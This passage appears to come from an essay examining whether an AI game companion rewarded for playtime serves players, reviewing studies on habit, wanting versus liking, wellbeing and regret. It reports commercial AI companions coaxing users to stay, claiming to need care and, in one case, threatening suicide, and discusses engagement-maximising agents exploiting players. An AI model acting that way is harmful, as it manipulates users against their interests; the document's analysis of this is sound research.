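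How much use is unwanted has to be measured. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that paid some people to use social media less for a while and let others set limits on their own future use. Use remained lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming, and people who could limit themselves did so, which suggests that they had trouble stopping. Using an economic model fitted to these results, the paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If 31% of the time on the castle server were unwanted in the same way, the player would do about 2.7 unwanted tasks on top of the six wanted ones, and utility would be 9.3 instead of 12, so the evening would still be well worth having. A large self-control problem is therefore compatible with most use being what people want, although the figure for games may be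 quite different.

### Steering an algorithm by saying no

People may not have to accept whatever the platform offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decline some offers to change what they are offered later. An algorithm that maximises engagement repeatedly offers one of two items. System 2 determines whether the person accepts, and system 1 determines how long they then stay. Everyone spends longer on item a, but some people find item b more rewarding. If these people always accept a, offering them b would not increase engagement.

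On the castle server, the AI player might propose either a raid, which keeps the player busy for 30 minutes, or some quiet building, which takes 15. Suppose the player gets a reward of 4 from a raid and 5 from building, and that most other players prefer raids. A refusal costs the player 4 now, but identifies them as someone who likes to build, and the AI player proposes building from then on. Let γ be the weight that the player gives to the next proposal relative to the present one. Accepting raids for ever is worth 4/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusal is therefore better if γ is above 0.8. If we take 1/(1 − γ) as the number of proposals that the player effectively looks ahead, the condition in general is

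1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where r(a) and r(b) are the two rewards. Here the player must look more than five proposals ahead. Shirali calls the required horizon the burden of alignment. A player with a shorter horizon accepts every raid and ends up serving the algorithm's objective. If a raid were worth only 2, looking 1.7 proposals ahead would be enough. The burden is thus heaviest when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one. Each raid then costs the player little, but the losses accumulate.

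The burden also depends on other players' preferences. If enough of them also liked building, the AI player would propose it from the start, and nobody would have to give up a raid to show that they prefer building.

Steering is easier when the player can signal disinterest without giving up much. Suppose the player can press a small button that says "not this", which lowers their utility by 0.2. The player can now press it and still join the raid about half the time, because pressing it signals some of the disinterest that refusing signaled before. The required horizon falls from 5 proposals to 3.2. In this model, the loss of utility makes the signal credible, since players who really want raids have no reason to accept it.

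These results assume that people know which items reward them and that the algorithm knows how each type of player behaves. They also assume that system 2 can always refuse, so they don't cover players who cannot turn down a raid. But Shirali cites studies that found signs that people do behave this way. If they do, logs are harder to interpret than revealed preference suggests, because a player may decline a raid they would have enjoyed just to influence what they are offered next.

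### Wanting more and liking less

In the two-system model, people overstay because of impulse, and their enjoyment of the items does not change. Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking adds the possibility that liking may fade while wanting persists. Time spent would then be a weaker measure of liking the longer a person had been exposed.

The most direct experimental test used chatbots, not games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with a total of 3,534 people. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with openly available weights, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it made the chatbot warm, personal, and quick to claim feelings and express interest in a relationship,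 while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. Varying the amount produced five versions.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, representative of the census, talked with one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

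After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful.

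Attachment did not fade in the same way. The researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. People who had talked with the relationship-seeking versions for a month were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

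Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between wanting and liking. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45% as both wanting and liking it more. They would expect one more person to want the chatbot more while liking it less for every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The interpretation goes a little beyond the measurements. The warm versions were still more engaging at the end, so people had not stopped liking them. Separation distress increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people may be sad to lose something they don't crave. Most importantly for the argument from engagement, the researchers set the schedule, so nobody could reveal a preference by talking for longer. Participants could choose to spend extra time saying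 goodbye at the end, and 44% of those in the four-week trial did, but overall the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

Commercial chatbots can also pressure people to stay. Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, collected diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users into continuing conversations and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this is, but staying to calm a companion that seems distressed does not show that a user wants to keep talking. Such bonds have not been shown to be addictions, however. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies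 of robots and chatbots found that the bonds can be meaningful but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

### Wanting to play and having to play

Players themselves describe a related difference between playing because they want to and playing because they feel they have to. Przybylski, Weinstein and colleagues (2009), in *Having to versus wanting to play*, called the first harmonious passion and the second obsessive passion. According to a blog post about the study, *It's Not The Video Game It's The Player That's The Problem* (2009), the researchers surveyed 1,324 members of an online gaming community, most of them men, aged 18 to 43.

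In one study of game players, researchers expected the style of play to depend on whether a person's basic psychological needs were met. Their theory lists these needs as autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence and relatedness to other people. Players whose needs were poorly met reported more obsessive passion (feeling that they had to play) and more hours of play, but they enjoyed the game less and felt tense afterwards. Those whose needs were well met reported more harmonious passion (wanting to play), more enjoyment and more energy after playing, but did not play more. If a developer had ranked these players by hours, those who felt that they had to play would have tended to rank near the top.

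People answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether frustration leads to compulsive play or results from it. Players also reported their own hours, which people do inaccurately.

In *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues avoided the last problem by using logs, and they followed the same people over time. In their first study, 555 American players answered short daily surveys for a month while their Xbox, Steam or Nintendo accounts recorded when they played. The researchers tested whether a good session made another one more likely, as it should if people continue what satisfies them. Players who rated their latest session one point higher than usual, on a seven-point scale of need satisfaction, were about one percentage point more likely to play in the next 24 hours, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The results were similar for the next 6 or 12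 hours and for minutes played.

Their second study used 101,602 sessions by 8,969 players of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning things with a jet of water. Every ten minutes or so, players answered in-game questions about whether they felt competent and were doing what they really wanted to do. Moving from the lowest answer to the highest would lengthen a session by an estimated 6 minutes and make the next one start less than 4 hours sooner. Players' answers rarely varied that much, and a typical variation would lengthen a session by an estimated half a minute or so.

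This evidence is a problem for the first premise because it comes from ordinary play that people were free to stop. Ballou and colleagues suggest that habit may explain short-term play better than satisfaction does, as when someone starts a game at nine because they always do. However, the studies covered people who had already chosen these games, presumably because they liked them. Satisfaction may still strongly influence which games people take up and whether they are still playing a year later. The small differences between one session and the next seem to carry little information about what a person wants, and an agent rewarded for minutes played would exploit them.

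### Whether people prefer what is good for them

The second premise is true by definition if we take a person's good to be the satisfaction of their preferences. But people have conflicting preferences, so this definition doesn't help until someone decides which ones count. If we instead take a person's good to be their wellbeing, the premise is a factual claim that we can test.

In the chatbot trials, the conversations people found more engaging did them little good or harm. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable, and felt slightly better immediately after talking to them. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks, and combined them into two scores. The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect on emotional health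 was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so a larger effect is unlikely. People assigned to emotional topics initially found their conversations more engaging than people assigned to politics did, but ended the month with marginally worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Przybylski and colleagues found that long hours of play were linked to lower wellbeing only among players with an obsessive passion for games. Even the link between passion and wellbeing was quite small once they accounted for how well people's needs were met in daily life.

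An extra hour of play may also do less harm than critics suppose. Ballou and colleagues asked players what they would have done if they had not played. In 40% of about 14,000 answers, players named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work or seeing friends. After those sessions, they rated how well their needs in life were met only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. Players may not know what they would have done, and the harm from lost sleep or unfinished work may appear later. But W in the two-system model may often be low, and unwanted minutes would then do little damage.

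### Rewards for coming back

Both premises could be true of every player, and an agent could still make people worse off by making it worse for them to leave. When the AI player knocks down a wall, the human player may sincerely prefer repairing it to leaving it in ruins, and may be right to. They would have been even better off if the wall had stayed up. Their choice shows what they prefer among the available options, but the AI player has changed those options.

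Many games reward players for logging in every day. Suppose a game gives 10 coins for each daily login, and 100 coins on day 7 to anyone who has not missed a day. A player will log in on day 7 unless they would have to give up something they value more than 100 coins. Day-7 retention will probably rise, although the game is no more enjoyable than before. A streak works the same way when its length is the prize, because the longer it gets, the more a player loses by missing a day.

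*Daily Quests or Daily Pests?* (2022) surveyed 178 people about login rewards, repeatable challenges and seasonal items in the games they played. Some found the rewards motivating, while others reported a fear of missing out or described collecting the rewards as an obligation or a chore. The survey does not show how much of the resulting play is unwelcome, and some people may be glad of a reason to return to a game they enjoy. Developers could investigate by removing the penalty for a missed day for a random half of their players. If those players logged in less often but enjoyed the game just as much when they did, they were probably happy to do without the missing logins.

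## Playtime and wellbeing: what studies with logged data found

Long sessions may be a good sign of players' wellbeing even if they are poor evidence of what players want. If people who played more were reliably better off, an agent could benefit them by maximising playtime, without knowing their preferences. Until 2021, nearly all research on this question relied on players' own estimates of how much they played.

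### Why researchers turned to logs

*Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) compared players' estimates of their playtime over the past two weeks with publishers' records for two games. The estimates were too high by an average of only 1.6 hours in one game and 0.5 hours in the other, but individual errors were much larger, with standard deviations of about 12 and 16 hours. The correlation between estimated and logged time was about 0.4 in both games. Ballou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between the two in the daily surveys for *All BANG, little buck*.

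Random errors of this kind make a real link look weaker. If hours and wellbeing correlate at 0.2, and estimated hours correlate at 0.4 with actual hours, a survey will show a correlation of only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, provided the errors are unrelated to wellbeing. Errors that are related to wellbeing can make a survey show a link that doesn't exist. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that more depressed people tend to overestimate their smartphone use. If unhappy players overestimate their playtime in the same way, surveys will make gaming look harmful even if it has no effect.

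Logs do not depend on memory, but they can include idle time, and they usually cover only one game or one console.

### What the wellbeing scales ask

Logs can replace only half of the data, since researchers still have to ask people how they feel. The main studies used these measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Sample item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Life satisfaction | Which step are you on, if the top is the best possible life for you and the bottom the worst? | 0 to 10 |
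| SPANE (Scale of Positive and Negative Experience) | Affect over two weeks | How often have you felt "pleasant"? | −6 to +6 |
| Single mood question | Affect at the moment | "How are you feeling right now?" | A slider from "very bad" to "very good" |
| WEMWBS (Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale) | General mental wellbeing over two weeks | "I've been feeling good about myself" | 1 to 5 |

The SPANE score is the average frequency of six positive feelings minus the average frequency of six negative ones. The WEMWBS score is the average of 14 items. The measures can give different results for the same person. For example, a player who has just lost a match may be in a bad mood and still rate their life at step 8 of the ladder.

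### From two games to seven

For the 2021 study, Electronic Arts and Nintendo emailed survey invitations to almost 600,000 adult players. Only 518 players of the shooter *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and 6,011 players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a gentle game about island life, finished the survey. Johannes and colleagues had matching logs for about half of these respondents.

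People who played more felt slightly better. Each additional 10 hours over two weeks was associated with a SPANE score 0.10 standard deviations higher in the shooter and 0.06 higher in *Animal Crossing*. Playtime accounted for about 1% of the differences in affect between players. The researchers calculated that a difference of half a standard deviation, which some health researchers consider necessary for people to feel an improvement, would take about 80 more hours of *Animal Crossing* in two weeks.

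Each person answered once, so the study cannot show what caused the link. Happy people may play more, or people with good incomes may be able to afford both better health and a console. The surveys also took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do.

For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) obtained logs from seven publishers, each for one game. The publishers invited players of those games to answer three surveys, two weeks apart, and the final sample had 38,935 people. The researchers tested whether, after people played more than their own average for two weeks, their wellbeing was better or worse than their own average over the next two weeks. Comparing players with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays the same during the study, such as personality.

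An extra hour of play a day raised affect by an estimated 0.03 points on the 13-point SPANE scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and lowered life satisfaction by an estimated 0.04 points on the ladder (−0.15 to 0.09). The researchers put the smallest change in affect that people notice at 0.26 points, so the average player would have to play about ten more hours a day to feel a difference. Players' motives predicted their later wellbeing better than their hours did, though the effect of motives was also probably too small to notice.

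The comparison does not control for influences that change from week to week. A holiday, for example, gives people more time to play and may also make them happier, which could hide a harmful effect of playing. Many people also dropped out, and only about 11,100 answered the third survey. The estimated effect of play on affect became positive when the researchers assumed that the missing players felt worse than predicted from the data, and negative when they assumed those players felt better. The design would also miss any effect that faded within a few days.

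Ballou, Sewall and colleagues followed Xbox players for three months and also found no link between playtime across the whole console and wellbeing (*Registered Report Evidence Suggests No Relationship Between Objectively Tracked Video Game Playtime*). The sample was 414 adults, who answered a survey every two weeks, according to PsyPost's *Extensive gaming shows no harm to adult psychological well-being*.

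### Winning a console

*Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found clear benefits. Consoles were scarce in Japan between 2020 and 2022, so shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. The study used these lotteries as a natural experiment within a survey that had 97,602 responses. Winners and losers should be alike on average, so a later difference in their wellbeing is evidence that winning had an effect.

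Some winners did not end up with a console, and some losers found one elsewhere. To estimate the effect of owning a console, the researchers therefore needed to scale up the effect of winning:

effect of owning = difference in wellbeing between winners and losers ÷ difference in the share who own the console.

Winning a lottery for a Nintendo Switch improved mental wellbeing by about 0.2 standard deviations. According to Osaka University's *Video gaming improves mental well-being, landmark study finds* (2024), owning a Switch improved wellbeing by 0.60, which implies that winning raised the chance of ownership by about a third. Owning a PlayStation 5 improved mental health by only 0.12 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.23.

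The calculation assumes that winning the lottery affects people only by getting them a console. If winners were also pleased to have won, or losers resented losing, the estimate is too high. The comparison also includes far fewer people than the full survey, with 1,773 in the Switch lottery. Josh McGiff, a lecturer in software engineering, told the Science Media Centre that the study did not distinguish between genres, or between playing alone and playing with others. Playing with others may have mattered a great deal during a pandemic.

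The lottery results are compatible with the near-zero effects in the other studies. The lotteries compared people who got a console they wanted with people who did not, whereas Vuorre and colleagues estimated the effect of an extra hour among people who already played. The first hour with a new game may do much more good than the third. Scimex's *Video games may level up your mental health* reports that the added benefit declined beyond three hours a day. An agent that prolongs sessions adds later hours, so the lottery results give only weak support for building one.

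### Mood during play

Surveys taken every two weeks cannot detect a lift in mood that lasts only an evening. *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play* (Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a lift in *PowerWash Simulator*, the cleaning game described earlier. Players reported their mood within the game at the start of a session and again as they played, giving 162,325 reports from 8,695 people.

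The average player's mood was 0.034 higher during play than at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vuorre and colleagues estimated that 72% of similar players get some improvement in mood, most of it in the first 15 minutes. If the same were true on the castle server, the player would have most of the improvement long before the AI player had to decide whether to prolong the evening. A longer session might still make the good mood last longer.

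The study had no comparison group, so the rise in mood may come from sitting down to relax and not from the game. Players whose mood falls may also stop early, which would leave the more contented ones to answer later questions. *New study reveals positive mood changes during video game play* (University of Oxford, 2024) warns that the game is probably not representative and suggests randomised trials that compare it with other leisure activities.

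### From the past hour to the past year

The 2025 study of Nintendo players by Ballou and colleagues covered many timescales. It recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, rather than through a publisher's mailing list. Nintendo then supplied the play records of those who agreed. The final sample of 703 people had played 150 games for more than 140,000 hours in total.

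Everyone took one survey, with the ladder, the single mood question, the WEMWBS and a scale of depressive symptoms that included the item "I felt hopeless". The researchers converted all the scores to a range of 1 to 5. They then compared people who had played different amounts, adjusting for age, gender, education and employment. These are the differences associated with an extra hour of play a day over the previous two weeks:

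| Outcome | Difference | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Mood at the moment | +0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Depressive symptoms | −0.06 | −0.19 to 0.07 |
| General mental wellbeing | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |

Every interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that any effect is too small to matter. The researchers tested for that separately. They reasoned that people notice a change of about 0.3 points on such scales and have about five hours of leisure a day. An effect smaller than 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 points per hour would therefore go unnoticed even if someone spent all their leisure on games. To rule out a larger effect, the whole interval had to lie between −0.06 and 0.06, and none did. Two of the estimates are above 0.06. The upper end of the interval for general wellbeing corresponds to an increase of 0.9 points with five extra hours of play a day.

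The researchers repeated the analysis for twelve periods, from the hour before the survey to the year before it. Again, no estimate differed clearly from zero, and none was precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect. The estimates were most favourable for play in the last hour or two, which fits the *PowerWash Simulator* results. However, only 30 people had played in the six hours before the survey, and people who have just played have also just had free time.

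The uncertainty comes mainly from how little participants played the logged games. They averaged 1.4 hours a week, and just over half had not played them at all in the previous two weeks. The logs left out games from other publishers, which made up 37% of participants' time on the Switch, and everything played on other devices, so someone who appears to play rarely may play every evening on a PC.

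A hidden cause could also mask an effect. Ballou and colleagues simulated a true benefit of 0.2 standard deviations per daily hour and found that, to hide it, a single factor would have to strongly influence both play and wellbeing, in opposite directions. They consider this unlikely, but several weaker causes could together hide a benefit. In *Ill Health and Grief Fuel Gaming, while Lethargy Slows It*, 393 players described 17 influences on both their gaming and their wellbeing, including illness, bereavement and pressure at work. For example, someone at home with a broken leg may play all day and feel miserable, even though the game is the best part of their day.

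### How gaming fits into a player's life

Ballou and colleagues also asked players to rate how gaming affected five parts of their lives, on a seven-point scale from "greatly interfered" to "greatly supported": work or school, social participation, cognitive health, emotion regulation and daily routines. A player's gaming life fit is the average of the five ratings.

People with higher life fit had higher wellbeing, however much they played. Each additional point of life fit was associated with a median increase of 0.24 points in wellbeing, and the association was statistically significant in all 48 of the researchers' models. These models combined the same four outcomes with twelve measures of playtime, but the life fit ratings stayed the same, so there were in effect only four tests of life fit. The researchers call the association an order of magnitude stronger than any they found for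 playtime. However, the raw estimate is three times the largest two-week estimate for playtime, and a point on a rating scale is hard to compare with an hour of play.

Life fit is a retrospective judgment of gaming as a whole, which makes it closer to endorsement than any logged number. Asking players this question may not be enough for developers, though, because the measure was an unvalidated draft and it is unclear whether it captures what its name suggests. Averaging also discards information. If gaming greatly interferes with a player's work, greatly supports their social life and makes no difference to the rest of their life, they get the same score as someone for whom gaming makes no difference in any area.

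People answered only once, so the direction of cause is also unknown. Happy people may rate everything in their lives favourably, including games, while people who feel low may blame gaming. Ballou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and some of their results support it. When they accounted for how well people's needs were met in life generally, the median difference in wellbeing fell from 0.24 to 0.11, and the typical result no longer met the study's threshold for statistical significance. Life fit also made no detectable difference to the link between hours and wellbeing. If gaming improved the lives of those who said it did, we might expect them to feel better the more they played, although the study could easily have missed such a pattern.

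Researchers could test the objection by asking the same people to rate television or cooking. If ratings of cooking predicted wellbeing as well as ratings of gaming did, the gaming question would mostly measure a general tendency to rate things favourably. Researchers could also check whether a rise in life fit comes before a rise in wellbeing.

### Logs from several platforms

Newer data make the second test more practical. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, provides records of 1.5 million hours of play on the Switch, Xbox, Steam and phones, along with surveys of about 2,000 British and American adults over 12 weeks. Participants reported on their wellbeing repeatedly, and on the perceived harms and benefits of gaming once a month. The records omit play on PlayStation, Switch games not published by Nintendo, and anything players chose to hide.

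*All BANG, little buck*, the first preregistered report from these data, used the American daily surveys. On days when players rated their latest session one point better than usual at meeting their needs, they rated their needs in life as a whole 0.24 points better met. As with life fit, players gave both ratings in the same survey, so a good mood could raise both. Ballou and colleagues had not yet published the planned reports on sleep and game genres.

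### Weak proxies and harmful ones

Playtime is a weak proxy for wellbeing because it carries little information about it. A developer who ranked players or versions of an AI player by hours played would learn very little about which players were doing well. Overall, the estimates do not suggest that increasing playtime makes wellbeing worse, which would make it a harmful proxy. Most are close to zero, more are favourable than unfavourable, and the console lotteries suggest a benefit.

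These studies do not show that an agent can safely maximise playtime. As Goodhart's law suggests, a link found in records of ordinary play may not hold once an agent starts prolonging sessions. The studies also include few very heavy players. In the seven-game study, for example, only 2.6% of playtime measurements exceeded three hours a day.

### How gains and losses can cancel out

An average near zero can also conceal large effects on individuals. In this invented example, an extra hour a day raises affect by 0.2 points for 60 players, lowers it by 0.4 for 30, and does nothing for the other 10. We assume that the effect is proportional to the time added:

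| Players | Effect per hour | Total effect if everyone plays 1 hour more | Hours added by an agent | Total effect with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +0.2 | +12 | 0.5 | +6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.4 | −12 | 2 | −24 |
| All 100 | | 0 | 1 on average | −18 |

If everyone plays an hour more, the average effect is zero, although 30 people lose more than the 0.26 points that Vuorre and colleagues consider noticeable. The agent also adds an hour on average, but it adds the most time for people who are worse off for it, perhaps because they find it hardest to stop. Average affect then falls by 0.18 points. Playtime has changed from a weak proxy for wellbeing to a harmful one, even though an hour of play still affects each person the same way. An agent that mainly prolonged the sessions of the 60 people who benefit would raise average affect instead.

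It is uncertain how much real players differ in this way. Vuorre and colleagues estimated that the effect of an extra daily hour of play on affect averages 0.03 points, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between games. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four games in ten would lower affect, mostly by very little. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven games, and it measures differences between games, not between people.

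In *Not All Play is Equal*, Hakman, Vuorre and Przybylski (2026) reanalysed the *Plants vs. Zombies* data from 2021 to look for differences within one game. They sorted 412 players into three groups by what they did in the game. Players who mostly explored and fought computer-controlled enemies scored about 0.9 points higher on the SPANE than either the moderately skilled players who mostly fought other people or the highly skilled players who did both. A difference of that size corresponded to about 30 hours of play over two weeks. However, happier people may prefer exploring, and the groups overlapped considerably.

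Hakman and colleagues found no evidence that the link between hours and wellbeing differed between the groups, though the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. So this study does not show who would gain or lose from longer sessions. Finding out would require measuring the same people many times while randomly varying how much they play.

### Whether wellbeing should be the target

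Developers might respond by rewarding an agent for wellbeing directly. The first difficulty is statistical. Suppose one version of an AI player raises average affect by 0.03 points compared with another. SPANE scores in the *Plants vs. Zombies* sample had a standard deviation of 1.9. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, developers would need about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1.9 / 0.03)² ≈ 63,000

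players in each group. The agent would get almost no useful information from one person's answers, which depend far more on health, work and family. If the castle player's father fell ill, the AI player's reward would drop however well it had behaved.

The other difficulty is that an evening of play can be worthwhile without improving wellbeing on any of these scales. The castle player may choose step 7 of the ladder both before and after finishing the great hall, and still be glad to have built it.

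## Regret and gratitude when players look back

Players feel regret or gratitude about something specific, such as one evening, one purchase or one game. Developers can trace these feelings to something an AI player did more easily than they can trace answers on a wellbeing scale.

### What regret compares

A player who stayed up until one in the morning regrets it only if they think another choice, such as logging off at ten, would have been better. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the psychologists Zeelenberg and Pieters, who call regret "a comparison-based emotion of self-blame". Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) likewise treat regret as an inference that a different decision might have changed what happened.

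A person has reason to regret a choice when they later place more value on what would have happened if they had chosen differently than on what did happen. They usually have to imagine the alternative, and they may imagine it wrongly. For example, a player who thinks they would have fallen asleep at ten o'clock instead of playing might have lain awake until one.

Several other reactions resemble regret but involve a different comparison, or none:

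| Reaction | What the person compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The outcome with that of another available choice | "I should have logged off at ten" |
| Disappointment | The outcome with what they expected | The trader's chest held only gravel |
| Guilt | Their conduct with a moral standard | They had promised to put the children to bed |
| Low enjoyment | Nothing | The evening was dull, but there was nothing better to do |

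Zeelenberg and Pieters also distinguish regret about an outcome from regret about how one decided. A player who buys a costume on impulse may like the costume and still wish they had thought about it first.

In learning theory, regret is a number that nobody has to feel. It is the reward that the best single action would have earned over T steps, minus the reward that the agent did earn:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

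Suppose the AI player is rewarded for minutes of play and again chooses between proposing a 30-minute raid and 15 minutes of building. If it proposes building in four of ten cases, its regret is 4 × 15 = 60 minutes. An agent that always proposes raids has zero regret, even if the human player regrets every raid.

### Why the time of asking matters

In a 1995 review, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec concluded that people regret their actions more in the short run and their inactions more in the long run. People can often repair what they did, or find some good in it. Something they didn't do has no definite outcome, so they can keep imagining more benefits from it, and the fears that held them back come to seem less serious.

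An evening of play is both an action and an inaction, because the player does nothing else with the time. The castle player may regret the late night the next morning. Ten years later they may have forgotten it but regret that they never learned the piano. Long-run regret can also be about playing too little. An AI player that sent everyone to bed at ten would prevent many regrets the next morning, but some players might later wish they had spent more evenings playing with friends they have since lost touch with.

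Developers who ask players about regrets only on the following day will mostly hear about things the players did, and will tend to favour an AI player that shortens sessions. Waiting ten years to ask is impractical, and a regret such as never learning the piano can't be traced to a single evening of play. A yearly question about what players wish they had done more of, inside or outside the game, would bring up at least some regrets about things they didn't do. Gilovich and Medvec wrote about regret in general, so it is uncertain how long the shift from regretting actions to regretting inactions takes for an evening of play.

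### Regret over playing and paying

The evidence about games is mostly indirect. In *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology*, Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues interviewed 150 adults in six European countries about their free time. Those who mentioned regret or guilt did so unprompted. Many called their digital free time unproductive, though this complaint applied slightly less to video games, films and other activities with a clear end than to endless feeds of short videos. The interviews help explain why people feel regret but don't measure how often they regret playing.

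Many players also play more than they think adults should. Kantar's *Connecting to the world of gaming*, a market research poll of more than 1,000 players in the United States, Australia and Britain, found that 59% thought adults should play for less than an hour a day. Only 37% said they played that little themselves, so at least 22% exceeded their own limit for adults. But people can exceed such a limit without regretting it.

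Neither study measured regret over purchases, which is easy to confuse with disappointment. Suppose a player pays €2 for a loot box, a package whose contents are revealed only after payment, and has a 1% chance of getting a rare cape. If 100 people buy one box each, about 99 will get no cape. Some of them may still think the gamble was worth €2, and someone who does get the cape may regret having gambled. Asking buyers whether they would buy again at the same odds would reveal more about regret than asking whether they liked what they got.

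Some players write negative reviews of games that, according to the store's records, they have played for thousands of hours. These reviews show that people can play a game for a long time and still disapprove of it, but not necessarily that they regret playing. For example, someone who enjoyed a shooter for 2,000 hours may advise others not to buy it because the latest update spoiled it. Players also choose whether to write reviews, so the share of negative reviews does not show how many long-term players are unhappy with the time they spent.

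### Which phone sessions people regret

Researchers have measured regret about phone use session by session. Phones are a different setting, though some of the features involved have counterparts in games.

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, studied 29 Android users for a week, using logs from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk, along with short surveys and interviews. People weighed what they had got from a feature, such as social contact or entertainment, against what they could have gained without the phone, such as finished work. Three kinds of feature tended to cause regret:

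- Feeds from accounts that people followed encouraged habitual checking but soon had little left to offer.
- Recommendations placed next to something useful, such as the search function, sidetracked people.
- Streams of very short items kept people watching for "just a bit more".

On the castle server, a daily login reward might encourage the same habitual checking. An AI player that kept offering small repairs would resemble the stream of short items.

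Guo and colleagues examined what people did within each app. Software on the phones of 17 people displayed the question "why are you here" when they opened an app in a sampled session, then captured the screen every five seconds. At 8 p.m., participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to classify 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity. In a test, its labels matched those of human coders on 79% of the screenshots.

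People most regretted sessions they began with no specific goal, and least regretted those in which they wanted to get something done. Sessions for entertainment, a category that included video games, films and music, caused less regret than browsing social media. Within social media, people regretted recommended posts and comments most, and private messages least.

People who opened an app to communicate reported only slightly more regret when they also did other things, such as scrolling (an average of 3.02), than when they only communicated (2.87). Regret averaged 3.95 when people had intended to browse social media from the start, so people often regretted doing what they had planned. Guo and colleagues suggest that fulfilling a worthwhile intention may leave people satisfied even if they drift afterwards. They examined drift only among people who had opened an app to communicate.

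### Predicting regret before a session

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) overstates this earlier result by saying it shows that regret is highest when people deviate from their goal. But the paper's own study suggests that staying longer than intended matters a great deal. Over a week, 21 people, mostly students, rated 1,445 social media sessions shortly after each one ended. Regret correlated at 0.48 with how far people felt they had exceeded their intended time, but at only 0.20 with session length. When the researchers put both measures into one model, the estimated effect of session length fell by half.

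However, participants reported playing longer than they intended and regretting the session in the same survey. Someone annoyed about a session may be more likely to remember having meant to stop earlier. An AI player could avoid this problem by asking at the start how long the person wants to play.

Regret also depended on what else people could have been doing. It was 0.30 points higher for sessions between midnight and ten in the morning than for daytime sessions of the same length (95% interval 0.03 to 0.58), probably because the earlier sessions competed with sleep. According to the abstract, regret was also higher after people had been using productivity apps, but the interval for that effect includes zero (−0.09 to 0.42).

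The researchers then tried to predict, before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than their median session. They used phone logs and an $80 smartwatch that recorded movement, heart rate and skin temperature. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen regretted session than to a randomly chosen other one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.74 on average when trained on other sessions by the same person, and 0.56 for people who weren't in its training data. Predictions from phone logs alone scored almost as high. The score reached 0.70, which the researchers treated as the minimum for practical use, for only 5 of the 19 people with watch data.

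Even 0.74 may be too optimistic. The researchers tested the model on a random 30% of each person's sessions, so the training and test sessions often came from the same day. The most informative data included the previous day's screen time and the day of the week, which are the same for every session on a given day. If a person regretted the Tuesday sessions in the training data, the model could therefore predict regret for the other sessions from that Tuesday. Predicting regret for a future day would probably be harder.

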